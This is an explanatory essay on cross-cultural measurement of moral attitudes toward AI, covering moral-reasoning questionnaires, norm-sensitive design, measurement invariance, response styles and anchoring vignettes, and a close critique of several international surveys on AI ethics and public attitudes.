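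A profession's habits may matter more than its code of ethics. Clancy and colleagues cite surveys in which engineering students reported more cheating at university than humanities and social science students did, although the groups had reported similar rates in high school. The students' original values can't easily explain this, which suggests that something about the courses, or about how engineering students see one another behave, caused the difference.

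### Two ways to score moral thinking

Researchers in this field mostly use two questionnaires. The older is the Defining Issues Test, which the American psychologist James Rest developed from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg thought moral reasoning develops through three levels: preconventional, based on self-interest; conventional, based on social order; and postconventional, based on principles of justice. Rest treated these as ways of thinking that one person can use at the same time.

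In the test's best-known dilemma, from the original version, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife. Participants think about whether he should steal it, then rate the importance of each consideration in a list. One is whether Heinz is willing to risk being shot or jailed (preconventional), another is whether people will uphold the community's laws (conventional), and a third is what values should govern how people treat one another (postconventional). The list also includes a few nonsense items to identify participants who are not reading.

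The current version has five dilemmas. In each, the participant ranks the four most important considerations, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, for a total of 50 points across the test. The main score is the percentage of points given to postconventional considerations. For example, someone who ranks postconventional considerations first and third in every dilemma gives them 6 out of 10 points each time and scores 60.

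Clancy and colleagues object that this test makes applying principles the most important part of ethical behaviour. When used across cultures, it can also make a disagreement about families look like a difference in moral development. A relative who says that the eldest son should hear the prediction because families here share such news is giving a conventional reason, and a patient who appeals to a general right to know is giving a postconventional one. If most people in one country answer like the relative and most people in another answer like the patient, people in the first country will appear to reason less well.

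The Moral Foundations Questionnaire doesn't rank kinds of reasons in this way. It is based on moral foundations theory, which Haidt and others developed, and covers five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one part, participants rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", which counts toward loyalty. Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5, and the score for each foundation is the average of its items.

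It is uncertain whether the five foundations apply outside the West. Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz (2019) tested a short version of the questionnaire in 30 societies and found the five-part structure in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples, but how strongly individual items were tied to the foundations varied between societies. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) found little support for the structure across 27 countries. These results limit how far researchers can compare national scores, because people in different countries may understand the items differently.

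The theory's supporters have revised it in response to such problems. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to build a new questionnaire that splits fairness into equality (people should receive the same) and proportionality (people should receive what they have earned). Clancy and colleagues don't defend the original list in detail and recommend adding other approaches, including "morality as cooperation", a theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation.

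Neither questionnaire mentions AI. Clancy, Bode and Zhu propose adapting them with items that force a choice, such as one between a program that is 75% accurate and can explain 25% of its decisions and one that is 95% accurate and can explain 5%. They expect forced choices to reveal intuitions that people would not express in an interview. The second program is 20 percentage points higher on accuracy and 20 lower on explanation, so the item shows which a person would give up when the two are traded one for one. Finding out how much accuracy a patient would give up for an explanation would take a series of questions with different numbers.

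### Engineering students in three countries

For *Exploring the Relationship between Moral Intuitions and Ethics Education*, Frye and Streiner (2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to first-year engineering students between 2021 and 2024. The 1,668 usable responses, about 46% of the surveys received, came from two American universities, one Dutch and four Chinese. The team discarded incomplete surveys and those from students who failed attention checks, such as a question on whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong.

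The average scores by country and by students' self-described politics were as follows. Another 481 students described themselves as neither liberal nor conservative.

| Foundation | United States (1,122) | Netherlands (166) | China (380) | Left-leaning (909) | Right-leaning (278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.58 | 3.30 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Fairness | 3.82 | 3.71 | 3.42 | 3.78 | 3.59 |
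| Loyalty | 2.39 | 2.43 | 3.25 | 2.35 | 3.16 |
| Authority | 2.39 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.17 | 3.03 |
| Sanctity | 2.66 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.48 | 3.09 |
| All five | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.85 | 3.22 |

The WEIRD thesis fits some of these numbers. Chinese students scored 0.86 higher than Americans on loyalty and 0.67 lower on care, and they put loyalty above care while the Americans did the reverse. But the thesis also predicts that Chinese students will care more about authority and sanctity, and the gaps between China and the United States on those were only 0.13 and 0.07. The Dutch, who are also WEIRD, had the highest scores on both. Fairness ranked first in all three countries.

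Students differed more by politics than by nationality on authority and sanctity. Right-leaning students scored 0.86 higher than left-leaning ones on authority, more than five times the largest gap between countries. The two comparisons overlap, because most of the students were American and Frye and Streiner did not separate the effects of country and politics. "Liberal" may also mean something different to a student in Dalian than to one in Pittsburgh.

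The study is exploratory. It gives averages without significance tests, and students at seven universities do not represent three countries. Because of the item about the country's history, some of the loyalty gap may reflect patriotism rather than loyalty to family. Students also answered in different languages, and some in Shanghai answered in English.

Frye and Streiner also conclude that ethics teaching raises students' moral scores. Students with some formal ethics teaching averaged 0.09 higher overall. They scored higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and lower on care and fairness, as the Chinese students did compared with the Americans. If more of the Chinese students had taken such classes, nationality could explain the result without any effect of teaching. Testing the same students before and after a course would be much more informative. It is also unclear why a higher total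 would be an improvement, since a student can raise it by thinking that disgusting acts are immoral.

The study's overall averages for the United States and China were identical, but the averages for care and loyalty were far apart. A survey that measured only how much people care about "ethics" in AI could easily make people in different countries appear to agree on AI principles when they don't.

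### Designing for norms

Even a designer who could measure people's values perfectly might not be able to predict what they will do. In value-sensitive design, an established method, designers identify the values of the people a technology affects and build it to fit those values. In *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?* (2023), Clancy, Zhu and two colleagues instead propose studying the rules that people in a community expect one another to follow, and designing around those.

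Clancy, Bode and Zhu give three reasons to prefer norms to values. Values predict judgments and behaviour poorly, they predict behaviour better in some cultures than in others, and people who share a culture often hold different values. Taras and colleagues likewise found that most variation in values lies within countries. But this third reason is in tension with the rest of the argument, because the claim that WEIRD people are mainly concerned with fairness and care is itself a claim that cultures differ in their values.

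Clancy, Bode and Zhu use "norm" to mean a rule that requires or forbids some behaviour, that people enforce by rewarding or punishing one another, and that helps them cooperate. Every known society has norms. Some are formal, like laws, but a law tends to fail when informal norms work against it. To study norms, the researchers would ask participants for their opinion on each question about AI, then have them rate from 0 to 5 how far their friends, family and coworkers feel the same.

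The medical staff in Nanjing show why this might help. Most favoured telling patients directly, yet most left the decision to the family. A designer who asked only about their values might build a system that sends each prediction straight to the patient, then find that nurses were ringing the family first. To learn about norms, the designer would also ask what nurses expect their colleagues to do, and who would blame them if a patient heard bad news alone. The system could then ask each patient at registration who should receive the results, and a nurse could cite that choice if a relative complained.

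One objection is that this explanation still relies on values, since a nurse who does what others expect may simply value harmony. Clancy, Bode and Zhu reply that the objection assumes people first see themselves as separate from the group and then decide to value it, which is not how most people in history have seen themselves. That may be right about self-concepts, but it doesn't make norms easier to measure. Clancy and colleagues say that values can be studied only through what people report, whereas norms are closer to behaviour, but their own follow-up question also relies on reports, about what other people think. Researchers would have to watch what happens on the ward to see the norm itself, and Clancy and colleagues call for more ethnographic work of this kind.

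The follow-up question is still useful because it can reveal when people are wrong about what others want. Suppose most patients in the hospital want to hear their own predictions, but each believes the others would rather leave it to the family. Nobody complains, so the practice continues. A system built around that practice would send results to eldest sons because of a preference most patients do not have.

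## When can survey answers from different countries be compared?

People in two countries can hold the same opinion but give different survey answers, because they understand the question or use the answer scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, but its people also report the most illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, while people in Bihar, an Indian state with poor schools and hospitals, report some of the least. Based on these answers alone, someone would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

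Surveys on AI ethics carry the same risk, and it's harder to notice because nobody can check a moral opinion against a death register.

### From a concept to a table of results

Suppose the invented hospital and a partner abroad want to know whether their patients care equally about privacy when an AI system uses their records. They first have to decide what they mean by privacy. A questionnaire about keeping records from companies and the government would miss the concerns of patients who mainly want to keep them from their relatives. If the concept takes a different form in each country, no later step can make the answers comparable. King and colleagues accept that their method, described below, would also fail in that case.

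A common mistake in writing survey items, the questions or statements that people respond to, is to combine two questions in one. This is called a double-barrelled item. A patient may agree with only half of "The hospital should keep my data private and explain its predictions", and the researchers can't tell which half she answered. If patients in one country focus on the first half and patients in another focus on the second, they have answered different questions.

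Translators can make a survey item stronger, weaker or vaguer. Researchers usually check for this by back-translation, in which another translator puts the item back into the original language and the researchers compare the two versions. Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, checked their Kinyarwanda and Filipino questionnaires this way. Back-translation can still miss a word that has the right dictionary meaning but different associations. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, wanted to ask people for a "story" they had heard about AI, and learned that in Japan this might suggest either a factual event or gossip. A back-translator would probably have written "story" again, so comparing the versions would not have revealed the problem.

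Trial interviews can help show whether people in different countries understand a survey in the same way. In these interviews, a few people go through the questionnaire and explain what they take each question to mean. Not every trial checks this. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about AI and its military uses. Its pretest confirmed that the online questionnaire worked, but that doesn't show that people in Taiwan and Spain understood the questions in the same way.

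Sampling causes errors when researchers reach different kinds of people in different countries. Jungherr and colleagues used online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and set quotas to match each country's internet users by age, sex and region. This is reasonable where most adults are online, but where only a third are, it would reach mostly urban, educated people, and any difference from Finland might be due to schooling rather than culture.

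Some researchers have tried replacing survey respondents with a language model that simulates their answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated answers with real ones from the European Social Survey. Within a country, the typical correlation between a person's simulated and real answers was at most 0.028, where zero means no relationship. A benchmark based on demographic details reached 0.210. A simulated survey could therefore reproduce assumptions about the French or the Poles without measuring their individual opinions.

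Researchers also have to deal with missing answers. In the nine-country survey, 6.6% of people in China but 28.5% in France said they could not assess any of the six military uses of AI. People who answered none of these questions were more likely to be older, female and less educated, and they were more opposed to autonomous weapons on principle. Averaging only the answers given would leave out many likely opponents, and more of them in France than in China. Jungherr and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the missing answers from each person's other answers.

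### The same attitude, two different averages

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group compared. Researchers usually describe it with a simple model of how an attitude becomes an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The intercept is a fixed amount that raises or lowers everyone's answers. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The error covers everything else, such as a slip of the finger, and averages out over many people.

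Suppose researchers ask patients in two countries how concerned they are about hospitals using AI on their records, on a scale from 1 to 5. In both countries, the average attitude is 3.0 and the loading is 1. In country A the intercept is 0, so the average answer is 0 + 1 × 3.0 = 3.0. In country B, the translator has used a milder word for "concerned", closer to "attentive", which people more readily apply to themselves. This raises the intercept to 0.5 and the average answer to 3.5. The researchers then report that patients in B are more concerned, although the average attitude is the same in both countries. A larger sample would make the estimate of 3.5 more precise but would not correct this error.

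Researchers test for invariance at three levels. The weakest, configural invariance, requires the same items to belong together in every country. Without it, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, scores on the scale cannot be compared between groups at all. Jungherr and colleagues, for example, averaged people's trust in China, Russia and the United States into one score. They checked its reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to the items rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Alpha was 0.78 in Italy but 0.30 in China, presumably because trusting one's own government has little to do with trusting the American one. Low reliability is a warning sign rather than a formal test of invariance, but a Chinese average on this scale would be hard to interpret.

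Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading in country B were 0.5, two patients whose attitudes were a point apart would give answers only half a point apart. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that researchers can compare associations when loadings are equal. For example, they can test whether older patients are more concerned than younger ones in both countries. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means the intercepts must be equal too. The two hospitals' survey fails at this level.

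To run the test, researchers force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries, and measure how much worse the model fits the data. By a common rule, the questions fail if an index of fit falls by more than 0.010. For the six questions on military AI, equal loadings lowered the index by 0.002 and equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015, so associations could be compared across countries but averages could not. When Jungherr and colleagues split the questions into lethal and non-lethal uses, equal intercepts lowered the index by 0.009, which narrowly passes. They advise treating the national averages as approximate.

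### A shift in a real questionnaire

Four statements about the risks of AI in the same survey seem to show a real shifted intercept. The team wrote the questionnaire in German, and its translators put it into English and then used the English version as the basis for all the other languages. Two of the statements became milder in translation. The table shows average agreement in Britain and Germany on a scale from 1 to 7.

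| British wording | German wording, in English | Britain | Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "is likely to cause" job displacement and unemployment | AI will destroy many jobs and cause high unemployment | 5.36 | 4.49 | 0.87 |
| Unchecked AI "could pose" existential threats | Unchecked AI will pose an existential threat | 5.60 | 5.03 | 0.57 |
| We risk losing control over our lives | The same | 5.34 | 5.05 | 0.29 |
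| AI will help parties manipulate voters | The same | 5.28 | 5.11 | 0.17 |

German answers average 0.72 points below British ones where the German wording is stronger, and 0.23 below where the wording is the same. The difference, about half a point, may come from asking Germans to agree that something will happen and the British that it might. France, Spain and Finland, whose versions came from the English, show the same pattern of differences from Germany, but Italy shows it only on jobs. These averages can't rule out that Germans are also calmer about unemployment. But Germany is 0.48 below Britain on the combined risk score, and the wording could account for about half of that gap.

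A back-translation from English would probably have exposed the change, but Jungherr and colleagues describe only a review by independent linguists. The problem has little effect on their main findings, which concern associations within countries. It would matter a great deal if a journalist used the data to rank countries by fear of AI.

### How much does a failed test matter?

*Cross-Cultural Comparability of Questionnaire Measures in Large-Scale International Surveys*, the report of a conference that the OECD hosted in 2018, notes that formal tests "very often reject" the assumption that people in different countries understand and answer questions in the same way. Researchers would have few surveys left if they discarded every one that failed these tests.

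Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, analyzed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Scalar invariance failed, so they used a statistical method called alignment to adjust for differences in how the items worked from place to place. It gave acceptable results for only two of the survey's four aspects of trustworthiness. On the adjusted scores, 62 of the 68 places changed rank, typically by three positions and in one case by 15, but the overall order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.971.

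Most of that reshuffling came from dropping two aspects of trustworthiness, not from alignment. When Yang and Ma compared rankings on the remaining two aspects before and after alignment, only 36 places changed rank, typically by one position. So a survey that fails the test may still distinguish the highest-ranked countries from the lowest, but the difference between 20th and 25th means very little.

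Researchers disagree about whether comparisons need invariance, as Yang and Ma recount. Christian Welzel and colleagues think the problem is overstated and that imperfect measures can still support valid comparisons. Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that non-invariance can distort averages, rankings and associations in ways that are hard to tell from real differences. The size of the distortion seems more important than whether a survey passes an invariance test. A shift of 0.05 barely changes a gap of one point, but a shift of 0.5 can create an entire gap, as it did for the two hospitals.

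The test also can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. It finds an item that is out of line with the others, as the German statement about jobs seems to be. If scores on every item in country B were half a point too high, no item would stand out, and the gap would look like a real difference in attitude. And if a survey has only one question on a topic, researchers have no other items to compare it with.

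### Response styles

A response style is a habit of using the answer scale the same way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence. Others tend to choose the ends of the scale or its midpoint. Weiss and Roberts cite a study of 21 countries in which extreme answers were most common in several African countries and in Southeast Asia, and least common in Germany. So two countries with the same average attitude could have very different shares of people who "strongly agree" that AI should be fair.

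Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, is the easier one to correct. Researchers can word half the items in the opposite direction, so that a concerned patient agrees with "I worry about who sees my records" and disagrees with "I don't mind who sees my records". If acquiescence adds 0.5 to every answer, she looks more concerned on the first item and less concerned on the second, and the two effects cancel. Rewording items this way doesn't correct a preference for the ends of the scale.

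Rankings and forced choices deal with both habits. A patient who has to put privacy, accuracy and explanation in order can't agree with all three or give them all the top mark. This is useful for AI ethics because most people will endorse every principle on a list, and the frameworks give little help when principles conflict. But rankings hide how much people care. A patient who would rate the three 5, 4 and 3 gives the same ranking as one who would rate them 3, 2 and 1, though the second may not care much about any of them. Rankings also don't protect against bad translation. If the word for "privacy" suggests secrecy in one language, privacy will probably rank lower there.

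### Rating the same imaginary person

King and colleagues proposed a way to directly measure differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate imaginary people in short written descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in these ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

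The two hospitals could add a vignette about Maria, who reads that her hospital uses AI on patients' records, asks for a leaflet and then forgets about it. Respondents rate how concerned she is, and the average is 2.0 in country A and 2.5 in country B, where the word for "concerned" is milder. Both countries are rating the same woman, so the extra 0.5 must come from the scale. Subtracting it from country B's original average of 3.5 gives 3.0, the same as in country A.

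The subtraction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale for Maria as they use it for themselves. It fails if patients in B readily call a stranger "concerned" but think it weak to say so of themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that people in both countries see the same level of concern in Maria. If patients in B hardly ever question a hospital, asking for a leaflet may look like a bold step there, and they may rate her at 2.5 because they see her as more worried. The correction would then remove half a point for a difference in scale use that doesn't exist.

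Simple subtraction also assumes that the shift is the same all along the scale. King and colleagues avoid this assumption by recording only whether people rate themselves below, level with or above each vignette. They tested this method by asking 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party. One of the five vignettes described Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses, and after the correction the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

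That result is plausible, but nobody has an independent measure of political influence to check it against. A comparison of eyesight could be checked with an eye-chart test. Slovak respondents saw better than Chinese respondents on the test but rated their own eyesight lower, and adjusting the ratings with vignettes restored the order from the test.

The method has done less well elsewhere. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tests both assumptions with objective measures of mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries, and finds that neither holds between countries. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* points out that meeting one assumption can also make the other harder to meet. More detail about Maria makes people more likely to picture the same woman, but it also makes her less like them, so they may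 judge her by a different standard than they use for themselves.

In surveys on ethics, the vignette also has to describe someone's attitude, such as Maria's concern, and leave judgments of right and wrong to the other questions. If it instead described a hospital that phones a patient's son, and people rated how acceptable that was, differences in their ratings might be the moral disagreement that the researchers wanted to find. Correcting for those differences would remove that disagreement from the results.

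### An eleven-country survey, read closely

Several of these problems occur together in a survey of AI ethics, *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*. Eryilmaz (2026) asked 127 people in 11 countries to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 5, and concluded that awareness of AI ethics differs between countries and professions.

The sample is too narrow for a broad claim about culture. All 11 countries are European, counting Türkiye, and the member societies of a European association of computing professionals distributed the questionnaire. More than half of the respondents were 18 to 24 years old. Each country had only about a dozen respondents on average, so a few unusual answers could change a national average a lot. Even if the countries didn't differ, the highest and lowest of the 11 averages would typically be about 0.9 points apart, assuming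 answers within each country have a standard deviation of one point.

Some items are also flawed because they combine several ideas. One is that AI "balances accessibility and transparency with privacy and security". Another joins the question of whether AI systems should have a "personality" to a claim that people use data fairly and legally. Most of the statements concern how AI performs now rather than what matters morally, so a Norwegian who disagrees that AI is free from discrimination may care about discrimination as much as an Italian who agrees.

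Eryilmaz reports an alpha of 0.98 and treats it as a strength. Alpha depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With twelve items, an alpha of 0.98 requires an average correlation of about 0.80 between items, which is very high for statements about emotional harm, unemployment, the environment and the law. Two of the statements are also critical of AI, while most of the others are favourable. Eryilmaz doesn't mention reversing the scores of the critical items. If they weren't reversed, people who said that AI serves humanity would also have tended to say that it degrades human emotional experience. People may have been agreeing out of habit, or the figure may be wrong. The high alpha doesn't show that the survey measures twelve ethical issues well.

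The largest country effect that the paper highlights is for the statement about emotional experience. Eryilmaz reports an eta squared of 0.125, meaning that differences between national averages account for 12.5% of the variation in answers, and calls this moderate. But small groups always differ somewhat by luck. With no real differences, the expected value is

(groups − 1) / (people − 1) = 10 / 126 ≈ 0.08

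The reported figure is therefore only a little above what chance would produce. A standard way to judge the excess is the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

F = (0.125 / 10) / (0.875 / 116) ≈ 1.66

F would have to be about 1.9 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between professions that the paper singles out, with an eta squared of 0.056 across five job groups, is also not significant at that level.

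The paper does not list the emotional statement among those with significant country differences, which fits this calculation. But it does list five others, and the text implies that their effects were smaller, so it is hard to see how they could be significant. Some people also seem to have skipped questions. The percentages for the seventh to eleventh statements are impossible with 127 answers but fit 108, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

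Eryilmaz does report a significant overall result for countries from a MANOVA, which tests several outcomes together. The degrees of freedom in its table show how many outcomes it tested. The first figure for the intercept should equal the number of outcomes, and the figure for country should equal that number times one less than the number of groups. Twelve statements and 11 countries would give 12 and 120, but the table has 2 and 22, which fits two outcomes and 12 groups. The twelfth group may come from a country name typed two ways. With 12 groups, the chance value of eta squared rises to 0.09 and F falls to about 1.5. The table for professions fits four outcomes. Countries may really differ on the two outcomes tested, but the paper doesn't identify them, so the result can't support claims about all 12 statements.

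The cultural explanations are also too flexible, because they use high trust to explain opposite results. Eryilmaz attributes Norwegians' greater concern about emotional harm partly to high trust in how they are governed, and the lower concern of Italians and Austrians to high trust in institutions. Eryilmaz acknowledges that the sample is small and selective, and recommends larger samples and culturally sensitive questions, but still draws conclusions about national cultures from differences that could easily be noise.

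### What better questions can't fix

Many published surveys have similar weaknesses. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, drawn only from certain journals and conferences. Of these, 38 did not report testing their questions before the main survey. Some authors may have done so without saying it, but readers can't tell whether respondents understood the questions. Eleven of the 44 papers had no author based in the country studied, and 14 claimed a representative sample.

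A survey sample can match the census and still give misleading results about minorities. Tahaei and colleagues cite two sets of British survey results. The smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one and 6% in the other, but the results for the European majority showed no such discrepancy. Surveys of opinions on AI could easily have the same problem.

They also criticise their own pilot, which collected 282 usable responses from six countries, one on each of six continents. They could have advertised it as a study "across six continents", although it was entirely in English and recruited all its participants from one online platform.

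Their broader objection is that surveys give people very little say. The researchers choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide what to publish. A survey counts as consultation, the fourth of eight rungs on a well-known ladder of citizen participation. This objection applies even to a perfectly translated questionnaire, and it doesn't show that the results are false. It matters when a company or ministry presents a survey as proof that the public took part in a decision. In the hospital example, a survey can show that patients endorse a rule, but it can't by itself give them a fair say in making it.

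Tahaei and colleagues suggest combining surveys with smaller qualitative studies and involving the people surveyed in choosing the topics and wording. Interviews can uncover meanings that the researchers never thought to ask about. A patient who ticks "agree" beside "My family may see my results" might explain that she means her daughter but not her brother-in-law. But a few interviews can't show how common her view is, and the typical qualitative study in the papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed had 12 participants.

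In deliberation, people discuss a question before giving a view. Patients, relatives and nurses could hear one another's reasons, learn how often the system's predictions are wrong, and propose a rule that no questionnaire offered, such as letting each patient name one person to call. But confident speakers can dominate a discussion, and a patient may say less in front of her eldest son than on an anonymous form. Researchers could also show people the results and ask whether the interpretation is right. They would need to do more than invite comments, since nobody wrote when Tahaei and colleagues gave their participants an email address for questions about the study.

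## How much do views of AI differ between countries?

Most international surveys about AI measure how people feel about it, and only a few cover which ethical principles people think it should follow. A patient who dreads a hospital's prediction system and a nurse who welcomes it may both think the patient should consent before it is used. Similarly, two countries can differ in their hopes and fears about AI and still agree on principles, or the reverse.

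### Hopes and fears

In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), research institutes put the same questions to people in their own countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports how about 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered three of these questions. Respondents said how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and how comfortable they would be having a robot operate on them.

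On average across countries, about 60% of people were worried about jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with the driverless car and about half were uncomfortable with the robot surgeon. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, with 82% worried about jobs, compared with about 43% in Finland, one of the least worried countries. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with both the car and the surgeon. Americans were more wary than average about driverless cars and jobs but close to average on surgery, so how a country compares with others can depend on the use of AI.

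Two larger surveys from September 2026 each covered 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a survey by Pew, an American research organisation, found widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern in a survey by the polling company Gallup. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The Pew and Gallup results can both be true, since a person may like AI and still expect it to leave fewer jobs. The two surveys largely agree about where people worry most. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup found high levels of worry in Western ones.

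The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in 20 countries considered AI as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious leader and journalist. They rated these occupations on eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, then rated AI's potential to have the same traits and their fear of AI taking over the role. People were more afraid when AI seemed to fall further short of what the job required. AI judges were the most feared in nearly every country, and AI journalists were the least feared. Countries differed more in their overall level of fear, which was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

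Americans are anxious in nearly all of these surveys. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports on a Pew survey of 25 countries in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only Italy matched that share. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs, which made the United States the third most pessimistic country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The United States and Canada were the most negative countries in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First (GZERO Media, 2026). Japan is among the least anxious countries in both the ISSP and the Max Planck study. South Korea is among the least anxious in the ISSP and in Pew's 2025 survey, where only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited.

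India is harder to classify because the studies disagree. Only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited in Pew's 2025 survey, and Public First found them among the most positive, but the Max Planck study found them among the most fearful. Differences in the questions may explain this, because someone can enjoy having AI on her phone and still be afraid of an AI judge. The studies may also have surveyed different groups of Indians. The Philippines is hard to classify too. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones, yet people in the Philippines, a middle-income country, were the most worried about jobs in the ISSP.

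### What a 6% between-country share means

Bautista and colleagues estimate that 5 to 7% of all variation in answers to their three questions lies between national averages. This between-country share is similar to the 1 to 7% in the re-analysis of Hofstede's values. It doesn't mean that countries' answers differ by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Suppose that attitudes follow a normal distribution, the total variance is 1 and the between-country share is 6%. The variance of the national averages is then 0.06, and the variance among people within each country is 0.94. If we pick two countries at random, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

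√(2 × 0.06) ≈ 0.35

The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times its standard deviation:

0.80 × 0.35 ≈ 0.28

So two random countries typically differ by 0.28 standard deviations. Now pick one person at random from each. The difference between these two people averages 0.28 in favour of the higher country, but it has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.94) ≈ 1.37, because people within a country vary so much. The chance that the person from the higher country has the higher score is

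Φ(0.28 / 1.37) = Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.58

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Someone guessing which of the two was more worried would be right 50% of the time with no information, and 58% of the time if they knew which country was more worried on average.

The countries at the extremes are further apart. Among 29 countries, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about one standard deviation, and a person from the highest country would outscore one from the lowest about three times in four. Finland and the Philippines fit this pattern. The shares of people who are worried, 43% and 82%, correspond to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. So differences between countries can account for a small share of the overall variation even when most people in one country aren't worried and four out of five in another are.

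Even the typical gap of 0.28 can matter when everyone in a country has to live under the same rule. Suppose two countries that far apart vote on whether to allow AI in hospitals, and one leans against it as much as the other leans in favor. About 44% would vote yes in the first and 56% in the second, so only the second would allow it. The gap also greatly changes how many people hold extreme views. If 2.3% of patients in one hospital object strongly enough to complain, about 4.3% would in a hospital where the average objection is 0.28 stronger. The second hospital would need almost twice as many staff to handle complaints, even though typical patients at the two hospitals have similar views.

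The figure of 6% could be too low. Careless answers and passing moods count as differences between individuals. If such noise made up 40% of all variation, the country would account for 6/60, or 10%, of the variation in people's real attitudes. The selection of countries probably lowers the share too, since 19 of the 29 are European, only South Africa is in Africa, and none are Latin American or Arab. But the figure could also be too high, because mistranslated questions and different response styles make countries look more different than they are. The timing could have the same effect, since some institutes collected answers in late 2022 and others in early 2026, after years of news about chatbots.

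### Views on ethical principles

The ISSP's 6% concerns worry about jobs, so it may not apply to ethical principles such as privacy or fairness. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested principles more directly, using the 11 from Jobin and colleagues' count of frameworks. The 829 participants, in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, imagined themselves as patients, loan applicants or students. Each participant chose 11 times between two AI systems, each presented with four principles that its designers had followed.

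Privacy had the most influence on participants' choices, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency, while sustainability and solidarity had the least. Germans didn't differ significantly from the overall pattern on any principle, and Americans differed only in giving more weight to trust. The largest contrast was between Australia and China. According to Carroll and colleagues' model, adding privacy to one of two otherwise equal systems would raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 59% in Australia, but only to 52% in China. The gap was similar for avoiding harm. Fairness and transparency mattered most to the Chinese participants, and privacy ranked about fifth.

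Some of this gap may come from how consistently people chose rather than from their ethical views. In this kind of model, people who choose less consistently appear to care less about everything, and the Chinese participants had weaker preferences than the overall average on nine of the 11 principles. Carroll and colleagues' test showed that the countries differed, but it couldn't separate differences in preference from differences in consistency. They also recruited the Chinese participants through one online platform and everyone else through another, so the two groups may have differed in how carefully they took surveys. The order of the Chinese participants' preferences is better evidence than their strength, because inconsistency alone would weaken all of them without changing their order much.

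Carroll and colleagues then sorted participants into four types by their choices alone. About 13% cared mostly about privacy and 8% mostly about safety, while 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The remaining 47%, whom they called "ethically disengaged", had no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. The types spanned countries, although Chinese participants were more likely to be disengaged and Australians less likely. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged may trust institutions to take care of ethics. But people who clicked at random to collect their payment would also end up in this group.

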